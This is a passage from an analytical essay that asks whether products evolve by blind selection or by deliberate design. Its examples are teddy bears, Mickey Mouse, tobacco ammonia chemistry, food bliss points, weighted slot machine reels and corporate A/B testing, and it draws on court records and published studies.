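Shoppers would find the same snacks on the shelf in all three cases. How much of that result is due to selection depends on whether one counts only the competition between makers or also the competition between recipes in each maker's kitchen.

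Biologists know this as the problem of levels. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) describes yeasts in which shortened copies of the mitochondrial genome, a small set of genes separate from the cell's main ones, replicate faster than full-length copies. The short copies can spread inside a cell even though they make the yeast less fit. A biologist who compared only whole yeasts would see them change between generations but could miss the competition inside each cell. For companies, Andersen recommends applying the equation first to corporations, then to the plants they operate, and so on down until there is nothing left to select between.

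Frank also explains that selection within groups matters more when many rounds of it happen for each round of selection between groups. A company that runs an A/B test every week goes through about fifty rounds of internal selection in the time it takes for one year's sales to help or hurt it. In such an industry, most of the selection may happen inside companies, where outsiders can't see it.

Even a correct split would not show what a maker intended. If a maker tests recipes hoping to find one that people can't stop eating, he intends to exploit them, even though all the change in his snack comes from selection. Another maker's snack may get sweeter because her supplier has started sending a stronger syrup. This would appear in the equation as change within the product, although she did not design it.

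Charles Darwin found that animal breeders could also change a breed without intending to, as Wasserman (2025) recounts in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*. Some breeders worked methodically towards a new breed. Others just bred from their best dogs each year and changed the breed anyway, choosing each dog deliberately but without planning the result. Darwin called this "unconscious" selection and thought it the more important kind. He wrote that the first person to pick out a pigeon with a slightly larger tail "never dreamed" that its descendants would become fantails.

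### Measuring teddy bears

The teddy bear is a useful test case because several researchers have measured it. Hinde and Barden (1985), in *The Evolution of the Teddy Bear*, studied only 15 bears from an exhibition at the Cambridge Folk Museum, the oldest from 1903. Later bears had higher foreheads, with a correlation of 0.52 between forehead height and date, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Their snouts were also shorter, with a correlation of −0.74, although snouts seem to have stopped shrinking by the 1930s.

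Hinde and Barden proposed a form of selection in which the types of teddy bear that leave the "shop ledges" fastest one year are more common there the next. They also saw a problem with treating this selection as blind, because toymakers know something about what sells, so their new designs probably lean toward what buyers already favour. That would put the teddy bear near the middle row of the table above. Fashion is a further complication, because the bears in the shops may change what people like.

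If buyers drove the change, it remains to ask which buyers did. Morris, Reddy and Bunting (1995), in *The survival of the cutest*, ran the experiment that Barrett described, in which only the older children preferred babyish bears. They concluded that the youngest children were not responsible for the bear's evolution. But Manzer and Harrington (2002), in *Infantile Features, Human Preferences, and the Evolution of the Teddy Bear*, found no effect of age among 504 people between 3 and 58. The results differ for small children, but older children preferred the babyish bears in both studies.

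Manzer and Harrington used four bears that were identical except for the length of the snout and the height of the forehead. Each person saw two of them and picked a favourite, and most also gave a reason. People chose the bear with both babyish features, a short snout and a high forehead, 196 times and the bear with neither 64 times. Their reasons were less reliable than their choices. People mentioned the snout 136 times, but only one person mentioned the forehead. Yet the bear with a high forehead and a long snout did slightly better than the one with a low forehead and a short snout, though the difference could have been due to chance. Some people said they had picked a bear because it was smiling or looked happier, although all four had the same mouth.

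If a toymaker had asked these customers what they wanted, they would have said a lot about snouts. Toys with higher foreheads could still have sold better without the buyers or the toymaker being aware of it. However, the experiment measured what people chose in a test, and there are no matching figures for what they bought.

### The replication

In *Did Teddy Bears Culturally Evolve to Be Cuter?* (2025), a French team, Borredon, Bulamac and colleagues, repeated Hinde and Barden's work on a much larger scale. They registered their predictions and methods in advance so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. They predicted that foreheads would get higher, eyes larger and heads rounder. They looked for five bears per decade, from the 1900s to the 1980s, from each of eight manufacturers in four countries, and found 250.

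Only the bears' foreheads showed a significant trend; eye size and head roundness did not. On average, the eyes sat above the middle of the face on the early bears and below it on the later ones. If foreheads had not really changed, chance would produce a trend that strong about twice in a thousand tries.

The forehead trend was also much weaker in the replication than in the original study. Borredon and colleagues report a correlation of 0.25, compared with 0.59 originally. (Hinde and Barden's own article gives the original figure as 0.52, but 0.25 is less than half of either.) Borredon and colleagues could not check the shrinking snout, the stronger of the two original findings, because their photographs did not show the bears in profile.

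Survivorship bias, which arises when a sample contains only things that have lasted, may explain some of the difference. Nobody can measure the bears that families threw away in 1910, and museums and collectors tend to keep the ones they find appealing. Borredon and colleagues point out that the effect may be greater for recent bears, because toy production grew and curators had more to choose from. Suppose a curator picks the cutest of 10 bears from 1905 and the cutest of 100 from 1955. If cuteness follows the same bell curve in both years, the later pick will still be about one standard deviation cuter on average. The bears in a museum could therefore get cuter over a century even if the bears that factories made did not.

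Borredon and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by picking at random when they found more than five bears from the same manufacturer and decade. But their bears came from collectors' books, museum and auction catalogues, and sites such as eBay, which also leave out the bears that nobody kept. Some of the dates were wrong, and some manufacturers had reissued old designs under new names.

The features that did not change are harder to interpret. Borredon and colleagues suggest that head roundness may have reached a "sweet spot" early on, the greatest exaggeration that people still like. The heads in their sample were slightly wider than they were long in every decade. If that was the ideal shape, buyers may have kept the average there by rejecting heads that were too long or too wide. Andersen and Holm call this stabilizing selection, which narrows the range of variants without moving the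 average. The first term of the Price equation can therefore be zero even when buyers are choosy.

This is plausible, but the averages would have changed just as little if buyers had never cared about roundness. Borredon and colleagues propose comparing toy bears with real ones to see whether the toys were exaggerated from the start. Old sales figures would also help, since if there was a sweet spot, the bears with the oddest heads should have sold worst. The researchers also mention evidence that people once saw teddy bears mainly as collectibles for adults, so cuddliness may not have driven sales in every decade.

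### Why a trend is not enough

Even a strong trend in foreheads would not reveal its cause. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, demonstrates this with three simulations in which songs get simpler for different reasons. Each simulation follows 1,000 singers for 20 generations, and every new singer learns from five singers from the previous generation. In the first, singers with simpler songs attract more learners. In the second, learners choose their teachers at random, but they forget details and fill the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, learners prefer the singers with the most complex songs, but forget so much that the songs get simpler anyway.

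The three graphs of falling complexity look almost identical. Selection explains the first, plays no part in the second and works against the trend in the third. Teddy bears could have changed in any of these ways. Buyers may have preferred high foreheads, or they may not have cared while toymakers drifted towards the familiar face of a baby. Buyers may even have slightly preferred the old bearish look and been overridden by toymakers, though the choices people made in Manzer and Harrington's experiment count against this.

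Nettle concludes that researchers can identify selection only if they measure success directly. They can do this in experiments such as DarwinTunes, which let listeners select among computer-made loops that no musician had shaped. Nettle also describes a study by Eriksson and Coultas that measured both processes in the spread of stories. Participants tended to choose the more disgusting stories to read, and what they passed on also tended to be disgusting.

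The speed of a change isn't a reliable guide either. Gould (1979), in *Mickey Mouse Meets Konrad Lorenz*, measured Mickey Mouse at three stages of his career and found that he grew steadily more childlike. His eyes grew from 27% to 42% of the length of his head, and his head from 42.7% to 48.1% of the length of his body. The drawings all came from one studio, so the whole change falls in the second term of the Price equation. Yet Gould was not sure that the artists "explicitly realized what they were doing", because the changes were so halting and piecemeal. He called the result an "unconscious discovery".

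Some of Gould's own evidence points to design. In 1936 the studio gave Mickey a disreputable rival named Mortimer, whose head was only 29% of his body length, compared with Mickey's 45%, and whose snout was far longer. Artists who could make a mouse look untrustworthy when the story required it must have had some practical grasp of these features, even if they could not have stated the rule. Even a studio that understood the rule perfectly might have changed Mickey slowly to avoid upsetting his fans.

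The same doubt applies to an argument about violins that Wasserman retells. Researchers who studied the sound holes of 470 instruments found that the holes had changed gradually over several centuries from circles to the modern f shape, which made the instruments more powerful. They considered the slow pace consistent with small accidents of craftsmanship followed by selection. But a violin maker who lengthened the holes a little each time, because the last violin had sounded louder, would have produced much the same instruments.

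### Evidence from before the sale

A finished product could have come about in many ways, so researchers have to find out what happened before it reached the shops. Internal records are the most direct source, and courts have forced some companies to hand theirs over. A design brief can show what its writer intended, and a dated test report can show when managers learned of a harm. Dates matter because people easily invent a strategy in hindsight for something that succeeded by luck. Missing records prove little, because people who share an aim don't always write it down.

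Rejected variants are less incriminating to keep and can be just as informative. In the snack example, only the failed recipes distinguish the three rows of the table. If the discarded recipes were less sweet as often as they were sweeter, the makers probably had no idea which direction to try. If all of them were sweeter, somebody had at least a hunch. A company that varied only the sugar already suspected that sugar was important, while one that also varied the colour, the shape and the box may have been searching blindly.

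The order in which rejected variants were made can also help distinguish design from selection. Wasserman describes the psychologist Dean Simonton's study of Picasso's preliminary sketches for the painting *Guernica*. If Picasso had known in advance what the final figures would look like, the sketches should have come steadily closer to them. Simonton concluded that they did not, and that Picasso had mostly accumulated different versions of each figure and chosen among them later. Successive versions of a game or a snack could be tested in the same way.

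Even complete records would not always separate the effects of design from those of selection. *Equations at an Exhibition* (2023) argues that the Price equation can mislead when selection and transmission in culture are hard to distinguish. A toy designer who looks at forty rival bears and then draws a new one from memory chooses among them and alters them in a single act. Assigning part of her drawing to selection and the rest to design would be arbitrary.

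The best evidence of whether designers understand their product is a prediction they make before a test. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues provide a model for this in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, where participants predicted which of two wheels would roll faster. Five pairs of wheels differed in how far their weight lay from the hub and five differed in balance, so the researchers could tell which of the two principles a participant understood.

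A company could do the same by having its designers write down which variant will win, and why, before each A/B test. Someone who picks the winner in 15 out of 20 tests is probably not guessing, because random guesses would do that well only about 2% of the time. The company would also need to test the reasons, since a designer can predict winners from a rule of thumb without knowing why it works. If she believes that cliffhangers keep people playing, she should be able to predict what happens when the company removes them but keeps the coin sounds.

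Designers probably understand their products only partly. According to *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, participants in the wheel experiments had learned basic physics at school and formed ideas about how the wheel worked. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* mentions a second study with the same set-up in which understanding did help people to improve the wheel. A company may likewise understand one feature of its product well and be mistaken about the rest, so researchers would need to test predictions for each feature separately.

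## What do the records of tobacco, food and gambling companies show?

Cigarette companies have had to publish far more of their internal records than food or gambling companies because so many people and governments have sued them. The largest case began in 1999, when the US government sued nine manufacturers and two trade organisations under RICO, a law written to fight organised crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against most of them in a 1,652-page opinion in 2006. Her findings are the best evidence that companies have exploited a human weakness on purpose. The industry's archives also show how much it discovered by accident.

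### Control over nicotine

California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* quotes Judge Kessler's finding that the companies "manipulated the use of nicotine so as to increase and perpetuate addiction". She ordered them to publish corrections disclosing that they designed cigarettes for "optimum nicotine delivery", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. Philip Morris and its parent company, Altria, replied that neither the law nor the trial evidence supported the ruling. An appeals court upheld the companies' liability in 2009.

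The lawsuit was about fraud, however, so the government had to prove that executives meant to deceive smokers, not that they meant to addict them. A company can lie about an addiction it caused by accident. But the nicotine finding also bears on whether the companies meant to addict smokers. They had denied controlling how much nicotine their cigarettes delivered, and Kessler found that they did control it, to keep people smoking.

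The extracts in Tobacco Control Laws' *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2009) describe the evidence of what executives knew, most of it circumstantial but some direct. In 1971, for example, the president of Philip Morris said on television that cigarettes posed no danger to pregnant women or their babies, although his head of research had told him otherwise two years earlier. In 1962, scientists at R. J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel and Winston, had called the evidence against cigarette smoke overwhelming.

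The companies also knew that people who switch to "light" cigarettes tend to take bigger or more frequent puffs, without realizing it, until they are getting their usual amount of nicotine. They wrote in internal documents that the smoker "will subconsciously adjust his puff volume and frequency". In court, they compared light cigarettes to low-fat biscuits, arguing that everyone knows eating more of them cancels the benefit. The judges rejected the comparison because people can count biscuits but don't notice how deeply they inhale.

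But even Philip Morris did not think it fully understood addiction. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* describes 1995 company slides that called nicotine "but one of the determinants of smoking behavior". A 1996 internal document noted that nicotine replacement products were a poor substitute for cigarettes. This view suited the company, because the Food and Drug Administration was then arguing that nicotine alone caused the addiction. But the puzzle was real. Like the people who improved the wheel in Derex's experiment, cigarette makers could adjust the part they understood and still be unsure why the whole product worked.

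### Flue-curing

The companies' aims cannot explain how people came to inhale cigarette smoke. Most pipe and cigar tobacco gives off an alkaline smoke that is too harsh to draw comfortably into the lungs. According to a story long told in North Carolina, this changed in 1839, when Stephen, an enslaved man on Abisha Slade's farm, fell asleep while tending the fire in a tobacco barn. He woke to find the fire nearly out and threw on some charcoal, and the burst of heat turned the leaves bright yellow. Buyers paid more for the yellow leaf, so other farmers copied the method. They later carried the heat through metal flues, which gave flue-curing its name.

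Rapid heating stops the leaf from using up its sugar, and a sugary leaf produces milder, more acidic smoke. Smokers can take this smoke into their lungs, from which nicotine reaches the brain within seconds. The historian Robert Proctor suggests in *Golden Holocaust* (2011) that flue-curing may be the deadliest invention in the history of modern manufacturing. The farmers who spread it were copying a colour and taste that sold well, and they made the smoke easier to inhale without intending to. Stephen's story may be partly legend, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because farmers had adopted flue-curing long before anyone could explain its chemistry.

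### Why Marlboro sold

A later improvement also began with a chance discovery, this time in a company laboratory. Philip Morris had long used ammonia for ordinary reasons, such as bringing out flavours, puffing up the leaf to save money and turning tobacco scraps into usable sheets. According to *From Tobacco Cigarettes to Electronic Cigarettes* (2021), the company was evaluating these sheets in the early 1960s when it discovered that some of the nicotine was in a form that vaporises easily and that the body absorbs well. *The secret and soul of Marlboro* (Stevenson and Proctor, 2008) dates the company's use of ammonia to "freebase" nicotine to the same period.

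Nicotine is either bound to an acid or free, and the free form acts faster. In water, the free share is approximately

f = 1/(1 + 10^(8 − pH)),

where a higher pH means a more alkaline liquid. The free share is about 1% at pH 6, 3% at pH 6.5 and 9% at pH 7. Smoke does not behave exactly like water, but the formula shows why ammonia is so useful. By making smoke slightly more alkaline, a manufacturer can triple the free nicotine without adding any nicotine at all. Philip Morris could therefore sell a cigarette with less tar and nicotine that still gave smokers the "kick" they wanted.

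By 1973, R. J. Reynolds wanted to know why Marlboro was selling so well. *Special* (Landman, 2001) reprints parts of a secret report by Claude Teague, a Reynolds researcher who compared the chemistry of the competing brands. He found that the most significant difference was in the pH of the smoke, and he judged Marlboro's high pH to be "deliberate and controlled". Every brand he surveyed with more than about 35 micrograms of free nicotine per cigarette had gained market share. By the formula above, a cigarette that delivers 1 milligram of nicotine would pass that level at a pH of about 6.6.

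Teague described a cigarette as "a system for delivery of nicotine to the smoker in attractive, useful form". This is a clear statement of a design aim, but he relied on a correlation when he attributed Marlboro's success to ammonia. Marlboro's advertising also featured the cowboy, one of the best-known figures in advertising, and Hanson and Kysar argue that decades of skilful marketing increased demand for cigarettes and made them seem less risky. Teague's comparison could not separate the effect of the ammonia from that of the cowboy advertisements.

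Some of Marlboro's other rivals were still looking for its secret years later. *2000 Tobacco Industry Projects* (2015), a catalogue of code-named research programmes, includes an attempt by Brown & Williamson in the early 1980s to compete with Marlboro using a mixture of ammonia and banana extract. The company then spent two years studying what made Marlboro better to smoke. In 1989 its chemists concluded that controlled ammonia processing was "the soul of Marlboro". Five years later the company tried to beat Marlboro Lights with a cigarette with different tobacco in its core and outer layer, but testers did not like it very much. Philip Morris itself experimented with scents of cinnamon, vanilla and honeysuckle.

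These rejected variants suggest a search that was only partly blind. The companies knew that ammonia and nicotine mattered, and had vaguer ideas about almost everything else. They also ran experiments to test cause and effect. Research notes printed in the Congressional Record (1995) describe a plan to start with a Marlboro, vary its ratio of nicotine to tar, and measure how fast people smoked each version and how acceptable they found it. This resembles Tinbergen's method of altering one feature of a dummy at a time. A company that only wanted to find the best-selling cigarette would not have needed to separate the effects of nicotine and tar.

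### The bliss point

Food companies have optimised their recipes just as deliberately, often without asking why people prefer the winning recipe. The best-known person doing this work is Howard Moskowitz, a food scientist and market researcher. In an interview with Retro Report, he describes giving people about eight sugar solutions of different strengths and having them rate each one for how sweet it tasted and how much they liked it. He found that liking rises with sweetness to a peak, which he calls the "bliss point", and then falls.

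If people taste a drink with three different amounts of sugar and rate each version out of 100, a researcher can fit a curve to the ratings to find the amount they like most.

| Sugar | Average liking |
|---|---|
| 4% | 50 |
| 8% | 70 |
| 12% | 60 |

The parabola through these points peaks at about 8.7% sugar, a recipe that nobody in the test tasted. A fitted curve can point to a better recipe between the ones tested, whereas an A/B test can only pick the better of the variants it includes. The method assumes that liking changes smoothly with sugar, but it requires no theory of why people like sugar.

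Real projects involve more ingredients. The journalist Michael Moss watched Moskowitz go through his work on a new Dr Pepper for Cadbury Schweppes, which wanted to add cherry and vanilla to the basic taste. According to Moss's article, reposted by Grandmother Africa, Moskowitz's team prepared 61 slightly different formulas, 31 for the regular drink and 30 for the diet version, and held 3,904 tastings in several American cities, an average of 64 per formula. With three flavourings to adjust, the curve becomes a surface. The simplest surface with a single peak has ten coefficients, and 30 formulas are easily enough to estimate them, though they would not explain why cherry goes well with vanilla.

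This process is deliberate but not exploitative in itself. Cadbury wanted people to like its drink, just as most cooks want people to like their food. Moskowitz's results also contradict the idea that food companies always gain by adding more sugar. In his account of a project for Prego, a brand of pasta sauce, he wrote that "More is not necessarily better", because people like a middle level of sweetness best. But the recipe people like best can still contain more sugar than is good for them, because taste tests don't measure the effects of eating a food for years. According to Grandmother Africa, half a cup of one Prego sauce contains more than two teaspoons of sugar.

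Food executives knew about the obesity problem by the end of the 1990s. *The Extraordinary Science of Addictive Junk Food* (Moss, 2013) describes a private meeting in April 1999 where the heads of America's largest food companies discussed it. After that, these companies could hardly claim they had never heard of the harm, although knowing about obesity in general is different from knowing that a particular sauce contributes to it.

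### Foods from tobacco-owned brands

From the 1980s, tobacco companies owned several of the largest American food companies, including Kraft and General Foods, which Philip Morris bought. If cigarette makers had learned how to exploit appetite and applied that skill to food, the recipes might show it. To look for signs of this, Fazzino, Jun and colleagues (2023), in *US tobacco companies selectively disseminated hyper-palatable foods into the US food system*, used industry documents to trace which brands tobacco companies had owned, then compared the nutritional content of those brands' foods with that of other foods between 1988 and 2001. Fortune (2023) gives the sample as 105 tobacco-owned foods and 587 others.

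Fazzino and colleagues counted a food as "hyper-palatable" if it met any of three criteria, which Fazzino had published in 2019.

| Type | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Fat and sodium | More than 25% of calories from fat, and at least 0.3% sodium by weight |
| Fat and sugar | More than 20% of calories from fat and more than 20% from sugar |
| Carbohydrate and sodium | More than 40% of calories from carbohydrate, and at least 0.2% sodium by weight |

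Fazzino and colleagues found that tobacco-owned foods were 29% more likely than the others to be high in fat and sodium, and 80% more likely to be high in carbohydrate and sodium. Chance alone would produce differences that large less than once in a hundred tries. Later writers have sometimes overlooked that these main findings concern salty foods, not sugar. *The battle over "food addiction"* (2025), for example, cites the study as proof that tobacco companies raised the sugar content of their foods.

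The data also don't prove that tobacco companies made the foods saltier. The Food Med Center's summary, *US Tobacco Companies & Hyper-Palatable Foods*, warns that the data came from different databases and cannot establish cause. The tobacco companies might have bought brands that were already salty. In the Price equation, that would be selection between brands, whereas changing the recipes after the purchase would be change within them. According to Fortune, the study suggests that new owners may have reformulated their products. Researchers could check by comparing each brand's recipes before and after its sale.

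The study measured what was in the food, not what anyone intended. The University of Kansas's announcement, *Study Shows Food from Tobacco-owned brands more 'hyperpalatable' than competitors' food*, goes further and defines hyper-palatable foods as "purposely tempting combinations" of salt, fat and sugar, although a home cook's cheese on toast could also meet the numerical criteria. Evidence of purpose has to come from documents, and so far these reveal less than Teague's report. NPR (2026) reports that a former head of Philip Morris thought cigarettes and ultra-processed foods were very similar businesses because both were cheap packaged goods with a huge market, which could equally be true of soap.

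By 2018, after the tobacco companies had left the food business, more than 57% of foods were high in fat and sodium and more than 17% were high in carbohydrate and sodium, whether or not a tobacco company had once owned the brand. If tobacco companies did lead in making such foods, their competitors must have caught up, and the recipes could survive without tobacco executives in charge. Alchian would expect a successful variant to spread this way, even if somebody designed the first one.

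*Examination of hyper-palatable foods and their nutrient characteristics using globally crowdsourced data* (2025) compared 17 countries and found that American foods were more likely to be hyper-palatable than those of most other countries, and foods from Italy and Germany much less likely. People in these countries presumably have similar instincts, so something else must account for the difference. Perhaps it is cooking traditions, regulation or the companies themselves, but the comparison cannot show which.

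### The dispute over ultra-processed food

In December 2025, the San Francisco City Attorney sued several large food companies over ultra-processed foods, which are industrial products made with ingredients and additives rarely found in home kitchens. The complaint follows the example of the tobacco cases and accuses the companies of colluding "with the intent of hacking human biological instincts and processes" to make people eat more (quoted in Ludwig, 2026, *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?*). It therefore alleges what Nozick calls a hidden hand, a joint plan behind products that competitors seem to have developed independently.

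The Consumer Brands Association, which represents large food manufacturers, replied that scientists have no agreed definition of ultra-processed food. Causation is also difficult to prove, because hardly anyone can say which snack made them ill, whereas a smoker with lung cancer can usually name a brand. In August 2025, a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed an earlier suit by Bryce Martinez, a young man who blamed such foods for his diabetes and liver disease, because he had not connected his illness to particular products.

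David Ludwig, an obesity researcher at Harvard, supports action against manipulative marketing but thinks the complaint is scientifically wrong. He considers its central concept, hyper-palatable food, circular because researchers define these foods by nutrient combinations they associate with overeating, then explain the overeating by saying that the foods are too palatable. He cites a review which concluded that tastiness affects what people eat but not how much. If he is right, a company could place a product exactly at its bliss point and win customers from rivals without making anyone eat more in total.

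Ludwig suspects that the speed of digestion is more important. In one experiment, volunteers ate two meals with the same calories and nutrients, but the carbohydrate in one digested faster. Four hours after the fast-digesting meal, they had lower blood sugar and felt hungrier than after the other. They also had more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in craving. The meals were equally sweet, so taste could not easily explain these differences.

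In his account, such foods became common without anyone intending harm. In the 1980s, nutritionists mainly blamed fat for obesity. In 1990, the US government asked the food industry to bring at least 5,000 reduced-fat products to market. Manufacturers replaced the fat with refined starch and sugar, which experts then considered harmless at worst, and used additives to make up for the lost taste and texture. They deliberately designed the food to be tasty while following official advice to make it healthier. If fast digestion makes people hungry again, they also increased their customers' appetite in a way that neither they nor the government had in mind.

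The companies would then resemble the sons in La Fontaine's fable, who got rich by digging for a treasure that wasn't there, but this is still only a possibility. Ludwig has long promoted the view that processed carbohydrates drive obesity, and he acknowledges that no theory of this kind has won general acceptance. Some of his opponents have interests of their own. *Beyond False Dichotomies in Ultra‐Processed Food Policy* (2026) argues that tobacco and food companies both optimised their products for repeated use while stressing personal responsibility. One of its authors has advised law firms on ultra-processed food, as the paper discloses.

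### How a slot machine misleads

Slot machines are clearer examples of deliberate design, because somebody has to program them. The anthropologist Natasha Schüll spent fifteen years researching machine gambling in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (Schüll, 2012). Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* goes through the features she describes. Designers first made the games faster by replacing levers with buttons and mechanical reels with video screens. The manufacturer Bally aims for 3.5 seconds a game, which allows more than a thousand games an hour. At 50 cents a game, that is over $500 in bets, although the machine pays most of it back during play.

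Other features affect what players believe about their chances. A standard reel has 22 symbols, and most people would assume that each is equally likely. If they were right, a machine with one jackpot symbol on each of three reels would hit the jackpot once in 22 × 22 × 22, or 10,648, spins. In a modern machine, a computer draws a random number and looks up which symbol to show. The designer can "weight" the reel by assigning many numbers to one symbol and few to another. This can lengthen the jackpot odds to one in 20 million, with each reel stopping on the jackpot symbol about once in 271 spins instead of once in 22.

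The weights can also create near misses, which are losses that look close to a win. Suppose the computer draws a number from 1 to 64. The designer assigns one number to the jackpot symbol and six to each of the two symbols beside it, then divides the remaining 51 among the other 19 symbols.

| Where the jackpot symbol stops on one reel | Equal weights | Weighted reel |
|---|---|---|
| On the winning line | 4.5% | 1.6% |
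| Just above or below it | 9.1% | 18.8% |
| Near misses for each hit | 2 | 12 |

The jackpot symbol hits the line about a third as often as before but narrowly misses it twice as often. A player who watches the reels will probably think the machine is more generous than it is. According to the review, a machine that paid out as often as its visible reels imply would return $1.85 for every dollar bet.

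Someone must have set these weights deliberately. Inge Telnaes, who patented the method in the United States in 1984, wrote in the patent that players should perceive a machine as offering better chances than it really does, within the limits of the law. He had a practical reason, since larger jackpots require longer odds, and physical reels with hundreds of symbols would look unpromising. But he knew that his solution depended on players misjudging their chances.

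Losses that look like wins may have begun by accident. Many slot machines let players bet on 50 lines in a single spin. A player who bets 50 cents and gets 20 back has lost 30 cents, but the lights flash and the bells ring as if she had won. On a machine with one line, a designer could program the bells to ring at every payout because a payout would normally be at least as large as the bet. If he then added 49 lines without changing that rule, the bells would also ring when players got back less than they had bet. A company could have kept this feature because people played longer, even if nobody had planned it.

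### What slot machine designers were trying to do

According to the publisher's description of Schüll's book, games, casinos and payment systems were "all designed to meet the market's desire for maximum 'time on device'". That aim is slightly different from creating addicts, which the book's title could suggest designers set out to do. Time on device is a proxy metric, and someone can try to increase it because he hopes to trap people or because he thinks that customers who stay longest are enjoying themselves most.

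The players' own behaviour makes the second motive more plausible. Many of the addicts Schüll met were playing to stay in what they called the "zone", a trance in which the rest of life disappears, rather than to win. Some disliked winning because it interrupted them. If a machine had no automatic mode, some players jammed the button down so that it would keep playing by itself. A designer who simply watched these players and removed whatever annoyed them would have built a faster, smoother machine that gave them what they wanted and made it harder for them to leave.

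Those players may also have had a large influence on the figures. In a review that the publisher quotes, Christopher Caldwell of the Financial Times says that addicts and problem gamblers provide about half of the industry's revenue in some places. A company that designs its games to raise revenue there will respond to these gamblers about as much as to all its other customers combined, even if its designers never think about addiction.

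Not all of Schüll's designers were so unaware. One compared the industry's protections for gamblers, such as voluntary spending limits, to "seatbelts that you can refuse to wear". He evidently knew that people were getting hurt and doubted that the protections would help, though this doesn't prove that he wanted the harm or deliberately profited from it. Some casinos also use loyalty card records to find problem gamblers and send counsellors to them, so they can identify at least some of the people their machines harm. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer describes executives whispering to their lawyers about whether a feature is legal, but this is weak evidence of bad intentions because the reviewer imagined the scene as a joke.

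The American Gaming Association, the casinos' trade group, says the problem lies "within the individuals" who gamble too much, not in the machines. The weighted reels are evidence against this as a complete defence, because they mislead anyone who judges the odds by looking. But most people who play slot machines do not become addicted, so differences between people must matter too. The reviewer similarly concludes that addiction comes from some mixture of the person, the product and the surroundings.

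He also raises a good objection to the claim that designers have mastered the psychology of addiction. In the 2010s, the makers of fitness trackers and language courses adopted many of the same techniques, including random rewards, badges and levels, yet he has never heard of anyone losing a job over a fitness tracker or neglecting a marriage over a language course. Such people may exist but not have been counted, or casinos may have hired the best designers. A simpler explanation is that the techniques work only in combination with something else that gambling has and language lessons lack. Designers may have known how to make slot machines more absorbing without knowing why people found them absorbing in the first place.

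### How the three industries compare

In each industry, companies deliberately improved something that had partly come about by luck.

| | Tobacco | Food | Slot machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What nobody planned | Flue-cured smoke that people could inhale; the effect of ammonia on nicotine | Possibly, low-fat recipes that make people hungrier | The use of coin-operated locks for gambling |
| What companies optimised | Nicotine delivery | Liking in taste tests | Speed and time on device |
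| What they understood | The chemistry of nicotine, and how smokers adjust to light cigarettes | Which recipe people like best, but not necessarily why | How weighted reels mislead players |
| Strongest evidence of exploitative intent | A court's findings, upheld on appeal | The claims in a lawsuit | A patent that relies on players' mistakes |

The industries' proxy metrics differ most clearly in how close they come to the harm. A company that designs a cigarette to deliver nicotine efficiently is working directly on the substance that keeps people smoking, so it can hardly avoid knowing what it is exploiting. Time on device is further from the harm, because a tourist and an addict can both spend three hours at a gambling machine. How much people like a food is further still, because people like good food as well as bad, and a researcher could spend a whole career looking for the tastiest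 pasta sauce without wishing to exploit anyone.

Part of the difference, however, may come from which records are available. Kessler ordered the tobacco companies to keep publishing documents from health lawsuits for another 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al* (2006). Most of what outsiders know about bliss points comes from a consultant who was happy to explain his work to journalists, and much of what they know about slot machines comes from an anthropologist and the people who agreed to talk to her. Neither the journalists nor the anthropologist could demand a company's rejected recipes or private test results. Before the lawsuits, when Teague's report was still marked secret, cigarette companies also looked like ordinary businesses that sold people what they wanted.

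## Do companies understand why their tested variants win?

Howard Moskowitz's team compared 61 formulas to develop one new Dr Pepper. Microsoft now runs 100,000 A/B tests a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026). Ron Kohavi started Microsoft's testing team in 2006, and much of what outsiders know about such tests comes from papers he has written with colleagues there and elsewhere. In 2013, engineers at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, reported that over 250 tests were running on a typical day and that almost every user was in about 15 of them at once. The tests could combine into 30 billion possible versions of Bing, far too many for anyone at the company to look at.

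### What counts as a win

Before an A/B test begins, the company sets a threshold for how clear the result must be. By convention, a difference between the variants counts only if, when the change has no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. If the new version wins by that standard and no other important metric has fallen, the company releases it to all users.

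The company also has to decide how many visitors to include. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ in a click rate of p, each group needs about

n = 16p(1 − p)/δ²

visitors. Suppose that 7.19% of visitors click on a square button, and the company wants to notice a relative improvement of 2%, to about 7.33%. Then δ is 0.0719 × 0.02, or 0.00144, and each group needs about 516,000 visitors. An improvement of 10% would require only a twenty-fifth as many, because n falls with the square of δ.

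The click rate in this example comes from a 2023 study by Dipayan Biswas and two co-authors, which reported that rounded corners raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the test on three large websites with over seven million users in total. The improvements were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was statistically significant at the 5% level. A company that trusted the first result might have spent years trying to explain a preference for curves that may not exist.

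Small effects like these are normal. Most changes at large companies move a metric by less than 1%, so the 20% rise in purchases from the green button imagined earlier would be highly unusual.

### Ideas that fail

Most ideas that companies test fail to improve the metric they were meant to improve, even though someone competent has usually judged that they will work. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects estimates of how often tested ideas succeed and calculates how many of the apparent successes are probably flukes.

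| Company | Ideas that improve the metric | Winning tests that are flukes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix | 10% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% |

The companies may count successes differently, so these figures are rough. Optimizely, which sells testing software, reports a similar figure of about 12% for the experiments in its data.

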